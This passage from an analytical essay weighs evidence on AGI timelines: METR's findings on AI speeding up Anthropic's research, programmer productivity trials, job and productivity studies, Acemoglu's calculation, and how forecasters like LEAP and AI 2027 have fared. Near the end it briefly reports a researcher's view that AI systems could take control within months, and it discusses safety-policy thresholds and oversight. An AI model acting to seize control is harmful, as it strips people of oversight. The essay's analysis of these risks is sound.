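The test is harder than much of everyday research because it gives no feedback. A researcher can abandon a bad idea after seeing the result of a first experiment, but a model taking TASTE has to predict the value of months of work without any experiments being run. Anthropic also explains that human judgement has to serve as the correct answer for tasks this hard to verify, so the benchmark uses pairs on which experts tended to agree. A model that saw something the experts had missed would lose points. The subject may matter too, since AI safety proposals often lack the clear measure of success that other machine-learning experiments have.

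Inventing a new method is harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test in which agents had to find an improvement as large as one from a recent paper they had never seen. That paper describes a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covers only one invention, which was already known to work, and most human researchers who tried to match it would probably fail too. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI could already replace a laboratory's best researchers.

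METR's findings on well-specified tasks suggest that AI can speed up a research programme once people have chosen its goal and how to measure success. It seems much less useful for deciding which programme to start. That is enough to speed up progress for a time, but if a company has chosen the wrong direction, its progress will only stall sooner.

### Compute as a limit

METR (2026) noted in July that compute for experiments is a substantial share of research costs at the leading companies. AI can write a thousand experiments overnight, but no company has enough chips to run them all at full scale.

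How much a shortage of compute limits progress depends on whether more labour can make up for it. In Cotra's model, a hundred times as much labour with the same compute gives ten times the progress, because researchers plan each experiment more carefully and learn more from it. If instead each useful idea takes a fixed amount of compute to test, labour beyond a certain point adds nothing. Research on large models may be closer to this second case, since a method that works in a small experiment may fail at full size, and only a large experiment can show that.

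METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot examine what would otherwise be important evidence.

### Anthropic's plan and what companies gain from each story

Anthropic openly intends to automate its research, which Mowshowitz described as the central plan in its prospectus. In the prospectus, the company also told investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

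Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold. But METR compared the new pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a slow stretch, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. The pace could therefore have doubled by METR's measure without doubling by the policy's.

Anthropic's public and private accounts of the speed-up from AI differ. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July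 models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has a financial interest in reporting fast progress, because it was selling shares and investors will pay more for a company whose products may soon improve themselves. But it also has a reason to stay just under two, because reaching the threshold invites stricter safeguards and government attention. The statement in the prospectus is also partly a legal precaution, because a company that warns investors about a development is safer from lawsuits if it happens.

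Google's two accounts also suited their settings. The October finding appeared in a safety report, where a large speed-up would have raised awkward questions about control, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a successful run of products to a newspaper. Because a company can benefit from reporting either a large or a small speed-up, its general statements are weak evidence without the measurements behind them.

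METR has less to gain, although it depends on companies for access. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its own forecast.

If AI were becoming mainly a consumer medium, it would have little effect on the pace of its own development, so even a speed-up well below METR's estimate is evidence against that view. The choice between AGI by 2031 and the normal technology view is closer. METR's index consists of benchmark scores, and the previous section already counted fast benchmark progress as evidence. The finding that AI caused much of that progress is new, and is perhaps twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2031 as under the normal technology view. Google's October finding favours the normal technology view, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 0.75. Multiplying the two gives a ratio of 1.5 in favour of AGI by 2031, which would raise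 someone's probability from 25% to 33%. METR's hidden evidence could justify a much higher ratio, but only for the few people who have seen it.

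## What studies of work and the economy find

Outside the AI laboratories, programmers with AI agents write much more code, but their employers finish only a little more software, and any effect in national statistics is small. The gain shrinks at each step from a single task to a whole economy, as the normal technology view predicts. This is weaker evidence against AGI by 2031 than it seems, because most of these studies cover AI that companies have since replaced with better models.

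### Trials with programmers

The best-known trial of AI at work found that it slowed people down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the trial, which METR ran in early 2025 with 16 programmers. Each had worked for years on a large open-source project and listed real tasks it needed, such as bug fixes. METR randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks, with equal odds, to be done with or without access to AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

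In one study, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and the programmers knew them well enough to need little help. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would do no better.

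The slowdown is over, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed still matters because much of the evidence about AI at work is people's impressions. Respondents to the survey that METR published in May 2026 estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the trial.

METR (2026) reported on a second trial in February, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI cut the time per job by 18% for the returning group and by 4% for the newcomers, though both estimates are also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and lower pay may have put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that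 would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if programmers leave out the jobs it helps with most. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that each take five hours, and AI halves the time for three of them but doesn't speed up the rest. AI saves 7.5 hours out of 50, or 15%. If the programmer keeps those three jobs out of the trial, it will measure no saving.

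Trials with less experienced people usually find larger gains. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of a one-person software team, cites a trial of 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI raised productivity by 26% on average, mostly among junior staff. Becker and colleagues object that such trials often measure productivity by counting lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise both without more useful work getting done, for example by writing longer code for the same job.

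Newer models help much more than those of early 2026, at least on one task. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure how much either model helped in total. The task also suits AI because a program's running time is easy to measure. But a gain this large between two models means a trial can be out of date before it is published.

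### From more code to finished software

Trials of individual programmers end when the programmer finishes the task. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton followed the work past that point, using records from a company that tracks software teams. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. If both groups were changing in similar ways before adoption, any difference that appears afterward is probably due to the tools.

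News coverage in October relied on the August version of the study, which found more code but no clear rise in finished work. Chen and Stratton revised the study on 14 November with newer data, which Woodruff (2026) summarises in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Change after a firm adopts coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | 718 | 655 |
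| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Changes submitted for review | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | no significant rise; 12% at most | +13.7%, of borderline significance |

The new estimate for finished tasks is above the top of the range in the August version. Agents improved in the months between the two versions, which may explain the difference, but the set of firms also changed. Either way, the claim that agents don't increase the output of finished software now looks doubtful, though the evidence that they increase the output of code much more looks solid.

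Code review, where a second programmer reads a change before it goes into use, accounts for most of the lost gain. After firms adopted agents, approval took 56.1% longer and reviewers wrote 38.6% more comments per change. Firms responded by moving people, cutting the labour spent on coding by 22.7% and raising the labour spent on review by 43.4%. They cannot easily fix the delay by hiring, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews.

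It is unclear whether quality suffers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in reported bugs. But *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 programmers from the analytics firm Faros. In that data, bugs per programmer and incidents per change grew several times faster than output. Woodruff suspects that firms paying to track their engineers are more disciplined than most, though Faros's customers pay for similar tracking.

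The losses were even larger in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026). IT Brew reports that agents working alongside a programmer increased lines of code by 741%, submitted changes by 65% and software releases by only 20%. The number of new apps in four app marketplaces rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues summarise the problem with an elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is low. If the two inputs start out equal and have equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity, the standard formula is:

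output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. Doubling the AI input while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of AI raises it by only 26%, because the work still requires human effort.

This limit lasts only as long as AI cannot do the human part of the work. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that researchers expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks. In Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its present speed, but rises by 341.4% by 2031 if review speeds up as much as coding. Over five years, those increases amount to average growth of about 10% and 35% a year.

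People are still the main reviewers, although 79.1% of the firms have adopted AI review tools. AI also falls short of a good employee in other work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its staff.

A review bottleneck in 2026 is perhaps 85% likely under the normal technology view and 65% likely if AGI arrives by 2031, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.76 for AGI. This evidence partly overlaps with the earlier finding that AI does worse on real work than on tests, so a ratio closer to 0.9 is more appropriate for someone who has already counted that gap.

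### Jobs

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, payroll records should show it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Experienced workers in the same occupations were not affected.

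The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses data up to June and puts the gap at 19%. The gap compares these young people's employment with that of their less exposed peers, so it is not the share who lost their jobs. Suppose employment in both groups started at 100. If the less exposed group rose to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89. If the less exposed group rose to 130, the exposed group would also have grown, to about 105. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is largest where AI mostly does the work itself rather than helping a person do it.

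The revision finds no sign of economy-wide job losses and presents its results as descriptive, not as proof of cause. The gap shrinks after adjustment for education. Part of it emerged before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it remains when technology firms are excluded, and rising interest rates do not explain it.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but their earnings and hours did not change detectably, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

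The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Danish surveys were done in late 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much, and most of the people surveyed already had jobs. A firm that keeps its staff but hires fewer beginners may not change anyone's pay or hours. Evidence from France fits this explanation. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022 firms' permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. They also found that fewer contracts have been ending, and that total employment at firms that use AI heavily is no different from employment elsewhere.

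*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey and found no significant rise in unemployment among new US graduates in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result. However, a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed, so unemployment could stay low while good entry-level jobs disappear.

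Employers describe a similar pattern. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 firms that use Claude, who reported few layoffs but less hiring. The firms often got the most value from AI by reorganising jobs around it, much as factory owners eventually did with electricity. All 58 are Anthropic's customers, so they probably use AI more successfully than most firms. Chen and Stratton had a broader sample, and in the August version of their paper they ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment after a firm adopted agents.

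Less hiring of beginners in occupations exposed to AI is evidence against the view that AI will mainly be a consumer medium, since an entertainment product gives firms no reason to hire fewer junior programmers. It gives little help in choosing between the other two views, because both allow AI to take over simple tasks first, and beginners do most of those.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on the whole economy comes from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated the gain in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment:

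productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The first term matters because even a large saving in one occupation adds little to total output when that occupation is a small share of costs. For example, if writing software accounts for 2% of an economy's costs and AI makes it 13.7% cheaper, the whole economy gains less than 0.3%.

Acemoglu chose his inputs as follows:

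1. AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, measured by the pay they account for.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would save 27% of labour costs on these tasks. This is the average from two experiments, one on professional writing (40%) and one on customer support (14%).
4. Labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is 14.4%.

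Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years. He then lowered this to 0.53%, because the experiments covered easy tasks and harder ones would gain less. Extra investment would bring the total rise in GDP to about 1% to 1.5%.

The formula is sound for small changes, but its inputs are old. Both experiments used chatbots from before 2024. The 23% figure comes from a study of when it would be cost-effective to replace human vision with cameras and software. Installing cameras in a bakery is a different kind of expense from buying an accountant an AI subscription.

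The table repeats the calculation with larger inputs. The middle column assumes AI could affect 50% of tasks, because a 2023 study by OpenAI researchers and a colleague put the share at about half when it included software built on top of language models, a category that includes agents. The other two 50% figures are guesses, generous compared with what Chen and Stratton measured but reasonable for a decade in which AI keeps improving. The last column assumes that AGI does all intellectual work, that this work makes up half of all tasks, and that AGI does it for a tenth of what people charge.

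| | Acemoglu's inputs | Larger inputs | AGI in wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 19.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those where firms use it within ten years | 23% | 50% | 100% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 50% | 90% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.7% | 24% |
| Extra growth in output per hour | 0.1 points a year | 1.1 points a year | 3.6 points a year |

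The last row allows for the extra equipment that firms buy when they become more productive. It divides the annual gain by 0.6, roughly labour's share of national income.

Acemoglu's formula multiplies its inputs, so modest changes to each one raise his estimate tenfold. The boost in the middle column is about as large as that of the 1995 to 2004 productivity boom. AI could therefore match the internet's economic effect without becoming AGI, if firms used it widely for work it can already partly do.

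The last column is much less reliable. It leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could make growth far higher. It also assumes that AGI spreads through the whole economy in ten years and that the workers it replaces find equally useful work. If either assumption is wrong, growth could be lower.

### What US productivity figures show

Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that American output per hour grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of about 1.4%. He based the estimate on strong GDP growth and revised job figures, which showed that employers had added far fewer workers than first reported. He thinks the benefits of AI are beginning to appear.

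One year of strong productivity growth is weak evidence that AI is making workers more productive. Productivity jumped in 2020 and then fell in 2022. The jump came when many low-paid service workers lost their jobs, which raised the average among those still working. Productivity growth was already above its old average in 2024, before many firms used AI agents. Building data centres also adds to GDP, whether or not the AI they run makes anyone more productive.

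Another approach is to add up the time that workers say they save. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming did this with an American survey from late 2024. Workers who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their hours, or 1.4% of all hours when non-users were included. The economists calculated that this could have raised productivity by 1.1% since ChatGPT's release. That is about half a percentage point a year over two years, well below the 1.3 points by which growth in 2025 exceeded its old average. People use AI more now, but METR's first trial gives reason to doubt people's estimates of their own time savings, and workers may not spend the time they save on work.

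GDP also leaves out most of the benefit of free AI products, as it does for search engines and online maps. AI could therefore be worth a lot to people even when measured growth is low, though low growth does suggest that AI is not yet doing a large share of the work firms pay for.

### How much growth would fit each expectation

Productivity figures become more informative when growth stays at a new level for several years. The rough thresholds below are for growth in American output per hour, and they follow from the internet's record and the calculation above.

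| Average growth over five years | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | AI has little measurable effect, or its effects are still to come |
| 2.5–3% a year | An effect about as large as the internet's |
| 4–5% a year | AI does much of the intellectual work in the economy |
| Above 10% a year | AI also speeds up research and does much of the physical work, probably through robots |

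Growth of 4% a year for a decade would exceed anything in American records since the Second World War. Some researchers consider a far more extreme possibility, called explosive growth. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines this as world output rising by more than 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years. AGI as defined here would not guarantee such growth, because a world with unlimited expert advice would still need people or machines to build houses and care for the sick. The review bottleneck in software is a smaller example of the same problem.

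Growth of 2.5–3% would not rule out AGI either, because the thresholds measure whether AI has transformed the economy, which would happen after AGI was built.

### Why present figures say little about 2031

Economic statistics and studies lag behind AI, partly because economists need months of data to measure its effects. The Danish study, published in 2025, covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. METR's time horizon for AI is doubling every few months, so models can improve greatly between the work a study measures and its publication.

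New technology can even lower measured productivity at first. If a firm of 100 people takes ten of them off their usual work for a year to redesign its procedures around AI, its output falls while its wage bill stays the same. The new procedures are a valuable investment, but they do not appear in the accounts as one. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. The effect is real, but a believer in AI could use it to explain away any number of disappointing years, so the explanation needs a time limit. If growth in output per hour is still below 2% in 2031, after five more years of heavy investment, the J-curve will no longer be a good explanation.

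Current figures are roughly what we would expect under both main views of AI at work. Growth between 1% and 3% in 2025 and 2026 is perhaps 90% likely under the normal technology view and 85% likely if AGI arrives by 2031. The likelihood ratio is about 0.94, so observing such growth would lower a 33% chance of AGI by 2031 to just under 32%.

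## What forecasters expect, and how they have done

Forecasters who study AI closely disagree by more than 20 years about when AGI will arrive. In spring 2026, the median expert on a large standing panel expected it in 2050. In November, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. The panel has underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, while the AI Futures Project's first scenario predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred.

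### The expert panel's date

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks the same people for new forecasts roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founding report, covers 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

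Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

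The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. With that chance included, the probability of AGI is about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 20% by 2039, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. A smooth curve fitted to these figures gives roughly 5% by the end of 2031.

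The wording also favours late dates. A system that a company keeps for its own research doesn't count, and neither does one that costs ten times as much as a person. If AI falls short in even one office occupation, that is enough to delay the date. The panel must then agree that AGI exists, which could take years if experts argue about it as they have about Astra.

The panel gave its median AGI date of 2050 before the year's most surprising results: Astra's release, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The panel was not asked for a new date in the ninth and tenth waves, which ended in July.

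### A technology of the decade or of the century

One LEAP question comes close to asking whether AI will be another consumer medium or something larger. The panel forecast where AI will rank in 2040 on a scale, devised by the American statistician Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by their effect on society. The table gives the average probabilities. The first row was calculated by subtraction.

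| Level | Past example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, technology of the decade, or lower | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

"Century" fits the normal technology view best, since Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with electricity. Someone who expects another internet might choose "decade" or "century", depending on how important they think the internet has been. On average, the experts give a 35% chance that AI will reach one of the two highest levels by 2040, which would mean a larger transformation than electricity's.

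The panel first answered this question in summer 2025. Among experts who answered both times, the share who rated "century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "decade" to "century".

Those shares exaggerate how far the panel has moved away from treating AI as comparable to credit cards. An expert who moves from 36% on "decade" and 34% on "century" to 34% and 36% has hardly changed their mind, but their most likely answer is now "century". The experts' average expected level rose by only 0.2, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by about 0.4. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

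A high ranking also doesn't necessarily mean explosive growth. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the tenth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts considered a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. Even then, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and gave growth of 10% or more a one-in-ten chance. Many of these experts would therefore expect slow economic change even if they accepted that AGI was near.

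In the same wave, the median expert forecast that American chatbot users would, on average, want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026. That is more than 20 times the price of a basic subscription, though a minority of heavy users would raise the average.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI companies automating their programming around the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because AGI can't arrive before today but could take many decades.

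The group's dates then moved later, before moving earlier again.

| Forecast published | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than the automated coder and comes later. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The November forecast puts it in the same year that Kokotajlo had just given for the automated coder, and two to three years earlier than Lifland had expected the automated coder.

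Readers may need to check which version of these forecasts a source uses. The AI 2027 website still links to the January 2026 forecasts as the group's latest, and *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), published in mid-November, gives the April dates. An article that relies on either is out of date by a year or more on the main question.

The ranges around the medians are also wide. In August, Lifland's 10–90% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo's was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030.

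These dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and that condition may not hold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. But a government could restrict a release without slowing the research behind it, so the two forecasts are compatible.

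### What the dates depend on

The group's original model uses METR's time horizons, so its forecast depends on a guess about how long a horizon an automated coder must have. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his guess from three years to one, measured at an 80% success rate. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier, because a horizon one-third as long takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach.

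The model is also sensitive to the shape of the trend. The best 80% horizon in April was about 1.5 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours, a working year, would take 10.4 doublings. At four months each, they would last until autumn 2029, so a median of mid-2028 requires the doublings to get faster. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that people disagree strongly about this, and that perhaps no finite horizon is enough.

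In August the group added two other inputs, revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. It prefers the speed-up and describes a simple version of the calculation:

months to the automated coder = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1))

Subtracting one removes the speed that programmers would have without AI. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Growing from 1 to 19 after the subtraction takes log₂(19 ÷ 1), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

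| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Speed-up now is 1.2, the top of METR's trial results in February | May 2029 |
| Speed-up now is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, based on Anthropic's staff surveys | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months, chosen for illustration | early 2030 |
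| Speed-up needed is 32, as in the group's full model | September 2028 |

The result depends more on the doubling time than on the target, and the doubling time comes mostly from surveys of people who tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The three inputs (time horizons, coding speed and revenue) gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But all three rose with the same models in the same year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods would be. Revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic has also slowed since August.

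METR's estimate became the main reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues compare several ways of using it and other data from Anthropic to forecast when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
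| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Nearly everything here comes from one company, and much of it from one report with its strongest evidence removed. The full model had assigned a very low probability to this much acceleration. The filtered forecast therefore comes from a small, untested part of the model, which further weakens its date. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they doubt that these would change their main conclusion.

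Some other forecasters also changed their minds in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI systems taking control within 6 to 12 months. Many others remain sceptical. Those who changed their minds were reacting to the same METR report, so their new views do not independently confirm it.

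### How AI 2027 has done

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70–90%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, progress predicted to take 13 months takes 20. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that coding would be automated 21 months later and that superintelligence would arrive 33 months later. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the dates become August 2027 and December 2028. But the pace could change. In February, leaving aside any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay both events further.

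AI 2027 predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's market value reached $500 billion four months later than predicted, while its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 also correctly predicted that AI assistants for errands, such as ordering food, would struggle to attract users while specialised coding agents spread.

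The overall percentage depends on how these results are combined. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories raises the February figure from about 65% to 75%, and taking the median raises it to 84%. The record on time horizons depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress slightly exceeded the central path of the group's model, but reached only 66% of the pace shown on a graph that the group published with an error.

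Even at 65%, this is a good record for such an unusual scenario. But the graded predictions cover ordinary progress in 2025, before AI was supposed to take over research. Someone can predict that kind of progress very well without knowing whether it will later accelerate sharply.

### How the panel and others have done

The panel's clearest mistake was about mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the experts answered, and the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

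Experts who gave low estimates argued that such problems need deep new concepts, and that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Some also noted that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so the 10% may partly reflect doubts about the timing of the award. That delay doesn't explain the results of a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

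*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites that survey and compares other forecasts with what happened. Todd is a LEAP panellist who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He also reports his own mistakes, including his forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
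|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

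Not every forecast was too low. Todd's own guess of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies now looks too high, and most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP or employment by now.

When an event given a 10% chance happens, that is only weak evidence of bad forecasting, because about one in ten such events should happen. Repeated mistakes in the same direction are stronger evidence, but these ones may share a single cause. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and that his own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters did the same, they misjudged one trend and repeated the error on every test that depends on it.

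Experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in a tournament that predates LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not cautious about every technology.

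Yearly predictions about products and markets have tended to err in the other direction, by expecting things too soon. State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. Many of the wrong ones were too early. For example, it predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the report's grading is harsh.

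Forecasts of AI as a new consumer medium can be premature, just as forecasts of AGI can. State of AI Report's predictions about consumer AI have done no better than its other predictions. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) marks three of them as wrong: a breakout game built on generative AI, an AI-generated game becoming the most watched on the streaming site Twitch, and AI agents making more than 5% of a large retailer's online sales.

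The report's newest list ends with an undefined prediction, "AGI 2027", which Lee points out nobody will be able to grade. Two other predictions on the list are far more useful. One is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an improved model. The other is that an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led research given equal time and compute. If both came true, they would remove two of the best reasons to think AGI is still far away.

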